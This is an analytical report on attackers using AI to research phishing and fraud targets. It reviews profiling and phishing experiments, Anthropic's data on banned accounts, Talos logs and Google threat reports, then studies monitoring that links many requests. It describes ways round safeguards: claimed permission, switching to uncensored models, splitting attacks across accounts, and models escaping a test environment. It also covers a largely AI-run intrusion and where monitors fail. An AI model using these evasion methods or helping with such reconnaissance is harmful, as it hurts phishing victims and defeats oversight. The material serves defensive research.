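Most attackers start with a name. In *Profiling for Pennies*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) started with the names and employers of 30 computer scientists who had agreed to take part. They compared human experts, ordinary AI products and an agent they had built for the task, and checked the results by hand. The table shows results for the human experts, two of the products and three of the agent's four versions.

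| Researcher | Facts per person | Correct | Time | Requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 15 | 100% | 18 min | – |
| GPT-4o with search and reasoning | 9 | 92% | 5 min | 0% |
| Meta AI, research mode | 18 | under 1% | 7 min | 0% |
| Agent using GPT-4o | 70 | 92% | 5 min | 30% |
| Agent using Gemini 2.5 Pro | 96 | 93% | 21 min | 3% |
| Agent using GPT-4.1 | 101 | 79% | 14 min | 3% |

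Among the ordinary products, GPT-4o was nearly as accurate as the best version of the agent but found fewer facts than the human experts, while Meta AI got almost everything wrong. The agent found far more facts than the experts but, unlike them, made mistakes. With GPT-4.1, about 21 of the 101 facts it found per person were wrong.

Chen and colleagues summarize their agent as over 90% accurate within ten minutes, for less than $3. Only the version using GPT-4o was both that accurate and that fast, and it refused 30% of requests. Refusals depended on the product as well as the model. Google's research product, running Gemini 2.5 Pro, refused every request, while the same model inside the agent refused 3%.

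The results probably overstate how useful AI is to attackers in general, because Chen and colleagues chose academics for their unusually full public records. The number of facts found also exaggerates the benefit, since few attacks need a hundred facts, and the man who phoned the finance director needed two.

In *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (2024), Heiding, Lermen and colleagues recruited 101 volunteers around universities and had an AI tool research about half of them. They rated 88% of its profiles accurate and useful. Another 8% described the right person but contained little of use, and 4% described somebody else. The volunteers had said where they studied or worked and in what field, which made them easier to find.

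The models in this study never refused to do the research, although most refused when the researchers openly asked for a phishing email. This fits the argument that safeguards that check answers one at a time will find little to block in reconnaissance.

### What it saves

The effect on time and money is the best measured of the three. Heiding and colleagues did the same work by hand for four people, spending an average of 23 minutes per person on research and another ten on writing the email. The fully automated process took none of their time and cost about four cents per email.

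Research made up 70% of the manual work, so using AI only for reconnaissance would save an attacker roughly that share of his time. He would still spend ten minutes writing each email, but he could write to about three times as many people in a day. That gain is useful but far smaller than the gain from automating everything, and the estimate is based on a sample of four.

The time AI saves matters most to attackers with many targets. Someone who wants to rob one building firm saves perhaps 20 minutes. At the pace of the experts in Chen and colleagues' study, researching 1,000 people by hand would take about 300 hours, and few fraudsters would do that.

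### Does research make people fall for it?

Heiding and colleagues randomly divided the volunteers into four groups of about 25. They sent each volunteer one email and recorded who clicked the link.

| Email | Clicked |
|---|---|
| Ordinary spam, edited to get past filters | 12% |
| Written by human experts | 54% |
| Researched and written by AI | 54% |
| Researched and written by AI, corrected by a person | 56% |

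The human experts' result suggests that the jump from 12% to 54% came from something other than research on each person. The experts hadn't researched anyone individually. Everyone in their group got the same invitation to join an interdisciplinary research project, which would suit a student in almost any field. It did as well as AI emails that drew on each person's own work, so researching people individually added nothing that this experiment could detect.

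But the experiment could detect only very large differences. With 25 people per group, the margin of error on the difference between two such click rates is about 28 percentage points either way. About 40% of the volunteers who explained their reaction to an AI email said that personal details from the research had made them trust it, compared with about 20% for the experts' email. Heiding and colleagues also point out that a single invitation is unlikely to suit a larger, more varied group, where individual research might matter more.

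The journal version, *Evaluating Large Language Models’ Ability to Automate Spear Phishing* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2026), reports the same click rates. It came out in June 2026, but its results are from 2024 and that year's models, so they aren't a second measurement.

*Engineered Persuasion*, a survey by Francia, Hansen and colleagues (2026), comes closer to isolating the value of the information itself. They had GPT-4o write phishing emails to 180 American workers, using details the workers had supplied, and varied only how much information it received about the recipient.

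| What the model knew | Convincingness (0–100) | Would open the link |
|---|---|---|
| Employer | 56.6 | 31.9% |
| Also name and job title | 59.5 | 36.4% |
| Also responsibilities | 60.7 | 36.3% |
| Also a coworker and a shared project | 64.3 | 43.0% |

Emails with more information drew more clicks, but only those with all of it drew clearly more than emails that mentioned just the employer. The improvement from adding a name and job title was small enough to be chance, and those are roughly what the man in the building firm's case got from his chatbot. A coworker's name and a current project are usually harder for an outsider to find.

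The workers knew the emails were phishing and only said what they would do, so the percentages don't predict behavior in a real office. The differences between the rows are more trustworthy, because everyone judged all four kinds of email under the same conditions. When workers said they wouldn't open the link, they said they would report the email 37% of the time with the least information and 28% with the most. Click rates would miss this drop, which would help an attacker because one report can warn a whole company.

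The largest test took place outside the laboratory. In *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, Czybik, Kouam and colleagues (2026) started with the email addresses of 7,700 people, collected personal information about them and measured how they responded to phishing personalised by a model. BIFOLD, the Berlin institute where some of the researchers work, announced the study in *AI Goes Phishing*. The announcement's headline says AI-generated phishing is three times as effective as generic phishing, while a subheading says clicks rose by a factor of 2.4. Either figure is much better evidence that personalised phishing works than the results Heiding and colleagues got from groups of 25.

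It is less useful for judging reconnaissance-only use because the model's text reached the recipients, so the increase doesn't show what the research would have added if a person had written the emails. The most direct test would have a person telephone somebody using notes that an AI had gathered. None of these phishing experiments did that, and it would be hard to get an ethics board to approve it. *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026), which also covers phishing built from public social media data, had people rate emails instead of sending them to the people they were about, because its researchers thought that testing on real targets raised substantial ethical concerns.

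### Choosing whom to attack

Herley (2012), a researcher at Microsoft, explains in *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?* why fraudsters should be selective about whom they approach. Sending a million emails is nearly free, but each reply leads to a lot of correspondence, and that effort is wasted if the person never pays. Herley calls people who take up this effort without paying the attacker's false positives. The rarer the people who will pay, the more selective the fraudster has to be, and if they are rare enough, the fraud is no longer worthwhile.

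This also answers the question in his title. A far-fetched story about West African riches puts off nearly everyone who would have backed out later, so the people who reply are mostly gullible.

Herley's argument implies that AI used only for reconnaissance could help most with choosing targets. A model that only does research can't handle the phone calls or correspondence, so it can reduce the effort attackers waste on them only by finding better targets.

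None of the experiments measured this effect, so it remains an inference. The closest result is for GPT-4's guesses at income, the attribute it guessed least accurately. Income is also a poor guide to whom to target. Herley points out that everybody knows who the richest people in the world are, but attacking them isn't a sure way to get rich. The fraudster needs people whose money he can get. To test whether a model can recognise them, researchers would need to know who had paid in the past, and that information is mostly in the fraudsters' own records.

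Fraudsters have a similar difficulty. According to Herley, they need to find many victims to learn to recognise good prospects, but they can't find many until they can recognise them. AI doesn't obviously solve this problem, because public web pages seldom record who has paid a swindler, although some victims complain online about losing money. Herley suggested that victims of one scam might be more likely to fall for a second that promises to recover their losses. False Witness later targeted such people, but OpenAI didn't report that ChatGPT had picked them out.

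When victims select themselves, attackers can also skip the research, as with Wrong Number's apparently random texts. This works much less well against a company, where only a few people can approve a payment. So if AI improves the choice of targets anywhere, it is more likely to do so in fraud against companies than in mass fraud against the public.

### Would attackers manage without it?

The experiments largely support the view that search engines already supply most of what AI finds, for anyone with the skill and time to use them. Chen and colleagues' experts found 15 facts in 18 minutes without a mistake. Lermen and colleagues write that their models used the same clues a skilled investigator would recognise, and that AI mainly changes the cost. AI may therefore add little except convenience for an attacker with one target.

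But the people in these comparisons were good at research. An unskilled attacker might gain much more from AI. None of the profiling experiments compared beginners using AI with beginners using only a search engine, which is the comparison we most need to judge how much AI helps ordinary criminals.

The experiments also leave out data brokers, companies that compile and sell personal information. A broker's file might well be better than a model's for home addresses and worse for what someone is working on this month, but this is a guess. AI's advantage over bought data could be small, and none of these studies measured it.

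A stronger objection is that attacks still need human labour. Heiding and colleagues calculate that AI can make phishing up to 50 times more profitable with large audiences, but they assume that AI does the writing as well as the research. They also leave out the time needed to turn a click into money, so they think their profit estimates are probably too high. Herley described this bottleneck in 2012. Criminals can steal millions of passwords, but to empty the accounts they have to recruit and manage people who move the money.

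When AI is used only for reconnaissance, the attack is still limited by how much work people can do. A fraudster who can handle ten victims at a time gains little from information on a thousand, unless it helps him pick the most promising ones. Labour limits espionage less, because a single recruit in the right office may be worth months of work.

Errors also weaken an attack. In Francia and colleagues' survey, a third of the comments on personal details were negative, usually because a detail was wrong, vague or didn't fit the job. One worker distrusted an email about lesson plans because the job didn't involve any. Such mistakes are even riskier on the telephone, where the finance director can question the fraudster.

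A person can catch many of the errors quickly, though. When Heiding and colleagues had someone review the AI's work before it went out, only 8% of the emails needed corrections to the research, and checking an email that needed no changes took about a minute. An attacker using a current model should also expect fewer mistakes than Chen and colleagues' table shows, because today's models are considerably stronger than the 2024 and 2025 models it covers.

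That expectation is safest for people like the academics in these experiments, who have a lot of accurate information about them online in English. The review *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations* (2026) covers a group of studies that automated the collection of open-source intelligence (information compiled from publicly available sources). None of these studies tested sources in languages other than English or deliberately falsified material. The young Indonesian men whom Date Bait defrauded would have been a much harder test.

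Mistakes don't always harm the attacker. If a police force uses a model to find out who is behind an anonymous account, the person it wrongly names may suffer most. Lermen and colleagues' agent named the wrong person in one of every ten answers, on accounts that were easier than most to identify.

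## Is this pattern common, and is it giving way to attacks run by AI?

To find out how many attackers use AI only to prepare, researchers need records of what attackers asked it. Experiments can measure what AI adds to an attack, but not how common this use is. The best public figures come from Guru and colleagues, who analysed the 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026.

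### What Anthropic counted

Anthropic summarized what each user had done, then matched the techniques in each summary to MITRE's ATT&CK catalogue. This produced 13,873 observations, covering 482 techniques and all 14 tactics then in the catalogue. The median account had used Claude for 16 techniques.

| Use of Claude | Share of accounts |
|---|---|
| Avoiding detection, by any technique | 84.4% |
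| Building capabilities, mostly malware | 69% |
| Disguising files or code | 64.7% |
| Collecting data from compromised computers | 55.9% |
| Weakening a victim's security software | 54.9% |
| Lateral movement (spreading inside a network) | 6.5% |

The written findings give no percentage for reconnaissance. Even an exact percentage would not show how common reconnaissance-only use is, because it would also count people who researched a company and then had Claude write malware to attack it.

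Of the accounts, 84.4% used Claude to avoid detection, which isn't reconnaissance, so at most 15.6%, or about 130 accounts, could have used it for reconnaissance alone. The real number is probably much smaller, since those 130 would include anyone who had Claude write phishing emails or malware without also using it to avoid detection.

In these counts, an attacker is listed as using a technique whether Claude carried it out or only wrote code for it, according to Verizon's *2026 DBIR* (2026), an annual study of data breaches that uses the first 11 months of the same data (793 attackers). So the 55.9% for collecting data doesn't mean that Claude was inside the victims' computers in more than half the cases. In many of them, it may have written a program that a person ran later.

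*What Anthropic's Attacker-AI Data Means for Detection* (Cardiet, Abzug and colleagues, 2026) describes that 55.9% as attackers pulling data from their own systems, and concludes that most AI use happens on machines the victim can't see. Guru and colleagues describe it as data from compromised systems, so the figure is not evidence for that conclusion. The conclusion may still be right if Claude mostly wrote the code.

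### Who is missing from the sample

The study included only attackers whom Anthropic noticed and banned, and who left enough detail for it to identify their techniques. Someone who asked two questions about a finance department would probably meet none of these conditions. Even if Anthropic banned him, a summary of his account would contain little to match to the catalogue of techniques.

Suppose 1,000 attackers use Claude to write malware and another 1,000 use it only for reconnaissance. If Anthropic catches and documents half of the first group but only 1% of the second, its sample will contain 500 malware writers and 10 attackers who used Claude only for reconnaissance. The second group will make up about 2% of the sample, although it includes half of the attackers.

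Reversing this calculation gives the real share from the sample share. The table shows the results for a sample share of 2% and for the upper limit of 15.6%.

| How much harder researchers are to catch | Real share if the sample shows 2% | Real share if the sample shows 15.6% |
|---|---|---|
| No harder | 2% | 15.6% |
| 10 times | 17% | 65% |
| 50 times | 50% | 90% |

Nobody outside Anthropic knows which row is closest to the truth, and Anthropic may not know either, because it can't count the people it didn't detect. The study is therefore consistent with reconnaissance-only use being either rare or the most common pattern.

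The choice of tool adds to the bias. About 80% of the attackers in the study had misused Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. People who only want to know who approves a company's payments have little reason to use it, so the study mostly describes attackers who write software. The study also covers only violations of Anthropic's rules on cyber activity, which leaves out most romance scams and influence operations.

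One part of the selection works the other way, because Anthropic's investigators found some of the accounts and may have had outside information about who was using them. A known espionage group could then end up in the sample even if its requests were harmless, much as Microsoft and OpenAI caught Salmon Typhoon. But this would add only groups that somebody was already watching.

### Logs from attackers' own machines

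Coding tools such as Claude Code, Codex and Cursor save what their users type, and Talos, Cisco's security research group, obtained these records from attackers' computers. *Keep going, bro. You've got this!* (Biasini, 2026) sorts what the attackers did into three categories: writing malicious software, scaling up criminal operations, and looking for software vulnerabilities.

Unlike Anthropic's data, these logs can include attackers the AI company never noticed, and they cover several companies' models. If reconnaissance-only use were common among people who use these tools, Talos would have had a better chance than Anthropic of seeing it.

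None of Talos's three categories is reconnaissance, although scaling up criminal operations could include some. This is only weak evidence that the pattern is rare. Talos could study only attackers who carelessly exposed their logs, and those logs came from coding tools, which also dominate Anthropic's sample. Someone who asks a chatbot a question in a web browser doesn't leave that kind of log. The two samples have different biases in who gets caught, but both are biased towards programmers, so their agreement that attackers mostly use AI to write code is weaker evidence than it seems.

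Biasini doesn't publish how many logs fell into each category. The sample may also include people who weren't attackers, because the third category covers "bug bounty" work, in which companies pay outsiders to report flaws.

### Starting from the victims

Researchers could avoid both biases by starting with attacks and working back to how they were prepared. The latest edition of Verizon's Data Breach Investigations Report (DBIR) covers more than 22,000 confirmed data breaches, and the *2026 DBIR Executive Summary* (2026) lists choosing targets among attackers' uses of AI. But the summary gives no figure for how often this happens, and after a break-in an investigator usually can't tell whether the attacker found a name through a chatbot, a search engine or a former employee.

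Verizon found that phishing made up 44% of the AI-assisted techniques for getting into a network, but phishing's share of breaches has barely changed in recent years. Verizon suggests that AI may not be making phishing more successful against the organisations in its data.

That reading is reasonable, but others are possible. The share could have stayed level while phishing breaches increased, if other kinds of breach increased as fast. The breach data also end in November 2025, while the AI data run to February 2026. And Verizon doesn't cover fraud against individuals, where it acknowledges that AI may have helped more.

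The most relevant attacks here are what Verizon calls pretexting, in which an attacker invents a story to talk a victim into something, often by phone. Verizon finds pretexting in 6% of breaches. A caller who knows the names and job titles in a department may well have got them from an AI system, but the call would sound the same to the victim if the caller had read them on LinkedIn. The 6% therefore most likely includes some cases in which AI was used only for reconnaissance, but nobody can say how many.

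### A campaign run mostly by AI

The most automated operation in Anthropic's data is an espionage campaign that the company disclosed in November 2025. It compromised government and critical infrastructure targets in several countries. According to Guru and colleagues, the operators set the direction and let Claude Code do most of the work. Claude mapped dozens of internet-facing services, exploited a weakness in a public web server, collected login credentials and used them to move through a victim's cloud systems. It then prepared tens of thousands of records to be downloaded, and a person directed the download.

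A person took the data, but Claude had already broken into the victims' systems, so it wasn't used only for reconnaissance. According to MITRE's catalogue entry on the case, *Anthropic AI-orchestrated Campaign*, Claude also searched internal tables to find the user accounts with the most privileges. This resembles reconnaissance but came after the break-in.

Accounts differ on how autonomous the campaign was. Splunk's *Anthropic Report Contrasts AI Fears to New AI Efficiencies* argues that the attack was not fully autonomous and that the group used the model like a "junior operator" within its existing automation. Splunk sells security software, but its description fits the facts Anthropic reported, since people set the goals and controlled the final theft. The disagreement matters more for predicting what AI will do next than for deciding whether AI only helped with preparation, because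 on either account the model broke into networks, which goes well beyond preparation.

The campaign also shows a weakness in counting the techniques an attack uses. It used 30, which is more than the median of 16 but about as many as dozens of accounts that Anthropic considered medium risk. Several low-risk accounts used more. The campaign stood out because Claude linked the steps together and decided what to try next, but ATT&CK has no category for that. A study based on ATT&CK could therefore miss much of a shift towards autonomy, even if its sample were perfect.

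### Did the whole group change?

One campaign can't establish a trend, but Guru and colleagues also compared the two halves of the year they studied. The share of accounts that Anthropic rated medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half to 56% in the second. The risk score combines the attacker's profile, the model's contribution and the impact.

Almost all of this rise was probably within the medium category. In the 11 months of data that Verizon used, fewer than 1% of the 793 attackers had a high or critical rating, which is at most seven people or groups. So the increase doesn't mean that more than half of these attackers ran campaigns like the one from November 2025.

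The changes in technique were modest too. Looking up accounts inside a network rose by 8.9% and automated data theft by 6.2%, while building capabilities fell by 12% and phishing by 8.6%. Guru and colleagues describe this as a subtle shift towards work inside compromised networks. They also acknowledge that better detection may explain some of the higher risk ratings. The most common techniques stayed much the same throughout the year.

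None of these figures shows reconnaissance-only use declining. The decline was in writing malware and phishing emails, which an attacker can do less of without changing how he researches his targets.

### Google's reports since then

The evidence for automation became stronger in the second half of 2026. According to CyberInsider, Google's September report describes a financially motivated attacker who broke into an organisation's cloud systems and used a group of AI agents to steal credentials from others. He built and launched the operation in less than six hours, and it collected thousands of credentials. The agents handled scanning and errors without constant supervision. Google's researchers considered the techniques ordinary, but the speed of the operation and the independence of the agents new.

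Google also found an exposed server running an agent-based platform called "Recon", which grew into a dashboard that could organise and validate more than 23,800 stolen secrets, such as credentials for cloud services. Checking whether a stolen password works generally means trying it, so the tool already combines reconnaissance with attack.

A Chinese-linked espionage group tried to design an agent that would study a target and decide what to do next, but Google didn't see the group get past trying to build the framework. Google also hadn't seen attackers fully automate the process of finding an unknown flaw and exploiting it against real targets.

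AI models have come close to this without an attacker directing them. Biasini cites a July 2026 incident, disclosed by Hugging Face and OpenAI, in which models escaped from a test environment, found and combined real vulnerabilities, and compromised production systems. OpenAI had relaxed the safeguards for the test. The incident is good evidence that models have the ability, but not of how often criminals use it.

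By autumn 2026, Google was describing attacks run by AI as established. *ARTEX and Friends* (2026), published at the end of October, covers "machine-speed intrusions" by attackers who use agent-based security-testing software. In November, Google Threat Intelligence Group titled its next report "Agentic Threat Activity Crosses a Significant Threshold". A shorter Google post from the same day, *Outpace automated cyber threats with security built for nonstop defense* (2026), said that the era of autonomous attacks had arrived.

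The post also promotes a Google security product that runs on Gemini, so its headline deserves some scepticism. The individual cases are better evidence, and they show that some attackers now let AI do much of the work in an intrusion. But Google, like Anthropic, publishes examples rather than a random sample.

### A passing stage?

On one reading, reconnaissance-only use belongs to a period when models could do little more than answer questions. An attacker whose agent is already researching a company can have it attack the company too, often for little extra money. Researching many people would also become more valuable, because human labour would no longer limit how many victims an attacker can handle.

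Palo Alto Networks' *Incident Response Report* (2026) describes attackers who use AI to research and try to enter hundreds of targets at once, then concentrate their efforts where they find a weakness. People still do some of the work, but AI makes the first attempt to get in, so this use goes beyond reconnaissance.

The pattern may instead last because it is cheap, needs no technical skill and is hard to notice. The evidence on skill is the most convincing. Biasini found that novices could create malicious tools with AI, but the tools were limited and the novices had trouble improving them. Asking AI who runs a finance department takes no technical skill. Research may remain the most useful thing AI offers to attackers who are good at talking to people but bad at computers.

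Some attacks also depend on a human voice or presence, though a voice is easier to automate than a meeting in person. In Verizon's data on simulated attacks, messages and calls to phones fooled people at a median rate 40% higher than emails did. Attackers therefore have a reason to keep telephoning, but they may not need to make the calls themselves. Europol reports that fraud centres already use voice chatbots to screen victims, and an attacker who trusts a chatbot with the first call may later trust it with the whole conversation.

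The argument from secrecy has more problems. An attacker does give an AI company more evidence if he has its model do more. The operators of the 2025 campaign left Anthropic a record of the break-ins themselves, while the man with the telephone would leave two questions. But this is a reason to limit AI to research only for attackers who fear getting caught or refused, and many don't seem to. In the Talos logs, models usually complied when an attacker simply claimed to have permission. When a model refused one attacker, he switched to an uncensored model, which completed the task.

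Attackers who are worried about monitoring can instead run a model on their own machines. Cardiet and colleagues expect some to do so as AI companies get better at detecting misuse. These attackers would not need to limit themselves to harmless questions, because no company would be reading them. Better monitoring could therefore push some attackers back to using AI only for reconnaissance and others towards using private models for the whole attack, and there is no good evidence on which group would be larger. Cardiet and colleagues work for Vectra, which sells tools that detect intruders inside networks, so they have an interest in predicting that AI companies will see less.

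Google's reports suggest that AI-assisted reconnaissance and attacks run by AI have been growing together. Google Threat Intelligence Group found that attackers were getting more out of AI for reconnaissance in the last quarter of 2025, the quarter in which Anthropic disclosed the largely automated campaign. In May 2026, Google wrote that attackers continued to use AI as a "high speed research assistant" while they moved towards agents. Gizmodo's *Silicon Valley's AI Agent Push Has Been Paying Off* presents the September findings as a move away from simple chatbots, but *Threat groups enhance cyberattack capabilities with AI* (Jones, 2026) reports that they include groups that use AI to find new targets.

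Both readings could be partly right, because the share of attacks that fit the pattern can fall while their number rises. If reconnaissance-only attacks grew from 900 to 1,200 a year and attacks run by AI grew from 100 to 1,200, the reconnaissance-only share would drop from 90% to 50%, even though there would be 300 more of those attacks a year. Something like this is the most plausible outcome for computer network break-ins, where agents can carry out nearly every step. In telephone fraud and recruitment by spies, the share will probably fall more slowly, because the attacker still has to win somebody's trust.

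## Can monitoring across many requests detect it?

A fraudster who makes his own phone calls may still ask a chatbot dozens of questions first, and the provider has a record of them all. Stateful monitoring combines that record with other account information to determine whether the account needs closer review.

### From weak signals to an investigator

The defender's work has four steps:

1. Collect weak signals. Software gives each request a suspicion score and records other things that attackers do somewhat more often than other users.
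2. Link the signals. The provider groups those that seem to come from one person or team, by session, by account or across several accounts.
3. Update the score. Each new signal raises or lowers the estimated chance that the session, account or group is malicious.
4. Pass on the highest scores. Investigators read those records and decide whether to close the accounts.

*LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (2026) gives two examples of signals for the first step. One is a user who keeps sending slightly different versions of a request that the model has refused. The other is a sudden change in a session's subject, for instance from harmless questions to sensitive data. Neither would pick out the man who asked about the finance director, because the model never refused him and he never changed the subject.

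Linking an attacker's requests is easy when they all come from one account. When they come from several, the provider has to find them among everybody else's quickly enough to act on them. Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, built a monitor that does this as requests come in. It turns each request and its context into a list of numbers that represents the meaning, and compares it with the centres of existing groups of similar requests. The request joins the nearest group if that group's centre is close enough, and otherwise starts a new one. The monitor keeps the most suspicious requests in each group. Once enough of these have at least moderate suspicion scores, a second model reads them together and decides whether they belong to one attack.

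The groups reduce the amount of computation. If the monitor regrouped all N earlier requests for each new one, the work would grow with N². Comparing the new request with M group centres takes work roughly proportional to M, which is much smaller than N. The second model is slow but processes few requests, so about 99% of the traffic in the tests passed with negligible extra delay.

### How three weak signals add up

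Suppose 1 account in 10,000 is malicious, and there are three signals, each 20 times more likely to appear in a malicious account than in a harmless one. If the signals are independent, each one that appears multiplies the odds that the account is malicious by 20. When all three appear, the odds rise from 1 to 9,999 to 8,000 to 9,999, and the probability rises from 0.01% to about 44%.

The table shows the same calculation for 1,000,000 accounts, if each signal appears in 60% of malicious accounts and 3% of harmless ones.

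| Signals the account shows | Malicious accounts | Harmless accounts | Chance that it is malicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| None checked yet | 100 | 999,900 | 0.01% |
| The first | 60 | 29,997 | 0.2% |
| The first and second | 36 | 900 | 3.8% |
| All three | 22 | 27 | 44% |

An investigator would read 49 accounts and find 22 attackers. At the same base rate, the single-request filter described earlier required reading about 106 flagged requests to find one attacker.

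Investigating only accounts that show all three signals would miss 78 of the 100 attackers. If the provider instead investigated every account with any two of them, it would catch about 65 attackers, but it would also have to review about 2,650 harmless accounts.

The 44% also depends on the signals being independent, and real ones seldom are. Someone who sells accounting software asks who runs finance departments, asks what those people approve, and does so for one firm after another, producing all three signals for one innocent reason. Suppose 3% of harmless accounts show the first signal, 20% of those also show the second, and 40% of those also show the third. Each signal on its own could still be 20 times as common in malicious accounts. But about 2,400 harmless accounts would now show all three, and the chance that an account showing all three is malicious would be 0.9%.

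Attackers' signals are also correlated, which helps the defender, but not enough to make up the difference here. Even if all 60 attackers who showed the first signal also showed the other two, the figure would be only 2.4%. A provider that treated the three signals as independent would estimate a 44% chance that it had found an attacker, when the actual chance was between 1% and 2%.

### What combining requests gained in tests

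In all the published tests described here, the attacker splits a task into parts, within one conversation or across several sessions or accounts. The researchers then compare monitors given one part with monitors given more.

The simplest way to monitor across requests is to follow one account. Brown and colleagues tested this in June 2025 with a program that keeps up to 30 of a user's most suspicious requests, out of as many as 400. A model then reads them together and labels the user harmful or benign. The harmful users' requests came from hard questions, mainly about biology, that safety-trained models refuse. The harmless users' requests came from an older set of questions that leading models almost always answer.

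The measure of success was AUC, the chance that a detector scores a randomly chosen harmful case higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. Random guessing gives 0.5. With Llama-3-70B, the AUC rose from 0.71 for single requests to 0.86 for users' request histories. With a smaller model trained on examples of these attacks, it rose only from 0.76 to 0.79. A history apparently helps most when the model can connect the requests in it.

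Most flags were still wrong. When the researchers set both detectors to catch 90% of the harmful cases, 84% of the single-request detector's flags were mistaken if one request in ten was harmful, and practically all were if one in 4,000 was. For the detector that followed users, between 81% and 87% of flags were mistaken at every mixture they tried. It was therefore far more accurate when harmful requests were rare, but an investigator would still have cleared at least four of every five users it flagged. The paper calls these figures false-positive rates, but they are the share of flags that were wrong. They can't be compared with the false-positive rates in the other studies, which are the share of harmless traffic that was flagged.

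Monitoring accounts one at a time does little against an attacker who uses many. Brown, Bhargav and colleagues tested their grouping monitor against this tactic in May 2026. They hid 50 attacks on hacking exercises, each divided among several accounts, in ordinary traffic from coding and web agents, with 10 or 100 harmless conversations for every harmful one. They repeated the test five times with fresh background traffic. An attack counted as caught if the monitor refused any of its harmful requests.

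| Harmless conversations per harmful one | What the monitor compares | Attacks caught | Harmless conversations with a refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | One conversation at a time | 75.0% | 2.72% |
| 10 | Related conversations across accounts | 81.1–87.2% | 2.35–3.09% |
| 100 | One conversation at a time | 55% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Related conversations across accounts | 65.8% | 1.47% |

At the same false alarm rate, combining accounts caught about 11 more attacks in every 100. The fall from over 81% to 65.8% in the busier traffic is partly due to the monitor's settings, since it also raised fewer false alarms there. It could catch 85.0% of attacks in the busier traffic, but only by refusing something in 4.30% of harmless conversations. The standard monitor would have had to refuse something in 9.01% of them to catch as many.

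In real traffic, harmless conversations probably outnumber malicious ones by much more than 100 to 1. If 1 conversation in 10,000 belonged to an attack and the monitor interrupted 1.47% of the harmless ones, fewer than 1% of the conversations it interrupted would be malicious, even if it caught every attack. The monitor could still help investigators decide what to read next, but a company could hardly close accounts based on its results alone.

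The third test, published in October 2026, also covers only single conversations but includes more kinds of monitor. Pramod and colleagues built about 6,200 synthetic transcripts of AI agents at work and compared 17 monitor set-ups. The table shows four that ran on the same model, with settings chosen so that each flagged at most 10% of harmless conversations. The last column shows how often the first flag came within the harm window described earlier.

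| What the monitor reads and judges | Harmful conversations flagged | First flag inside the harm window |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's current message | 78% | 33% |
| The whole conversation, for what the tasks add up to | 96% | 17% |
| The whole conversation, for the agent's current action | 94% | 43% |
| Passages that a first model picked out of the conversation | 93% | 50% |

Seeing the whole conversation raised detection from 78% to 96%. However, this test permitted false alarm rates several times those in the test of linked accounts, so 96% here is not a better result than 85% there. The figures in the last column are also somewhat inflated, because Pramod and colleagues chose the best threshold after seeing the results. When they fixed it beforehand, the share of first flags inside the window dropped by about 12 percentage points on average.

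*Magnet* (Isak and Dressman, 2026) reports a bigger improvement from a different method. Its monitor ignores what users say they want. It records what the model has given each user, compares that with expert-written lists of the components of known attacks, and flags a user who has collected enough components of any one attack. On 336 scenarios, this monitor caught 75.0% of the attacks, while one that judged each session separately caught 44.6%. About 95% of each monitor's flags were right, but harmful cases made up a far larger share of the test than they would of real traffic. Isak and Dressman also assume that the attacker keeps to one account and doesn't adapt to the monitor.

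In all these results, a monitor with more of the record catches more attacks. The size of the gain varies, as expected, because the tasks, the traffic and the tolerance for false alarms all differ. Several of the monitors ran on small or older models, so a provider that used a current one might do better, but some attackers would also do better than the simulated ones. Brown, Bhargav and colleagues had six people attack their monitor for two months with full view of its scores. The researchers used what they learned to improve it, but still concluded that a determined attacker could hide some of the evidence.

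### When the record stops before the harm

Every harmful record in the three main tests belongs to a complete harmful task. The record is harmful because someone asks for the dangerous answer, or an agent breaks into the system or sends the stolen data. When AI is used only for reconnaissance, the record ends before any of these steps, even if all the requests are linked perfectly.

The tests give some indication of how much this matters. Brown, Bhargav and colleagues recorded how far attacks had got when an ordinary monitor first caught them. Attacks that stayed in one conversation were easier to catch, but on average the monitor caught them as they were gaining access to the target, after reconnaissance was over. In their improved monitor, the second model raises the alarm if it finds a concrete step of an exploit in an already suspicious record, or several sessions that form an offensive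 plan. It lets isolated or educational material through, so it would correctly pass two questions about finance departments under those rules.

Pramod and colleagues had a model mark the point at which each conversation first became harmful, and they instructed it not to count "reconnaissance of public sources". A monitor that raised the alarm during such research would therefore get no credit for good timing. This rule is sensible for their purpose, since an agent shouldn't stop whenever it looks something up. However, a monitor with a perfect timing score might still be unable to recognise reconnaissance.

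Their monitors raised many alarms early, but this is weak evidence that monitoring could catch an attacker who uses AI only to prepare. Nearly all the gap between the two columns of results comes from flags raised before the harm window opened, often on preparatory steps. However, of the 21 early flags that the researchers inspected, 20 came in conversations that already contained something harmful, such as a draft of a deceptive email. The monitor that judged what the tasks added up to mostly fired on the user's request for the harmful step, just before the agent's first harmful commitment. An attacker who plans to make the phone call himself never sends that request.

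The monitors also seem to react to how harmful a conversation sounds. Pramod and colleagues copied the harmful conversations but changed them so that the agent refused at the first harmful step. Most of the monitors that judged the agent's actions still flagged between 28% and 48% of these copies. A monitor that responds to alarming language may do well on a test full of it but poorly on reconnaissance requests such as questions about job titles.

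The opening of an attack may reveal little about its purpose. For one part of the benchmark, the researchers mixed steps from harmful tasks with steps from harmless tasks on similar subjects, which often began with the same research. In 94 of the 582 resulting conversations, two nearly identical user messages appeared next to each other, one from the harmful task and one from the harmless task. No monitor could tell which was which from those messages alone. It would need later messages in which the tasks diverge, and when AI is used only for reconnaissance, the tasks may not diverge until after the person has closed the chat.

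The test by Isak and Dressman has the same gap in its scoring. Its phishing task starts with research on a target, but the scale used to judge whether an attack succeeded awards no points for that step. A user who did only the research would count as having achieved nothing.

### How strong would the signals be?

The way signals combine explains why a longer record may not help. The table shows how many independent signals it takes to make an account more likely malicious than not, starting from a probability of 1 in 10,000.

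| How much likelier each signal is in malicious accounts | Signals needed |
|---|---|
| 20 times | 4 |
| 5 times | 6 |
| Twice | 14 |
| 1.5 times | 23 |
| Equally likely | No number is enough |

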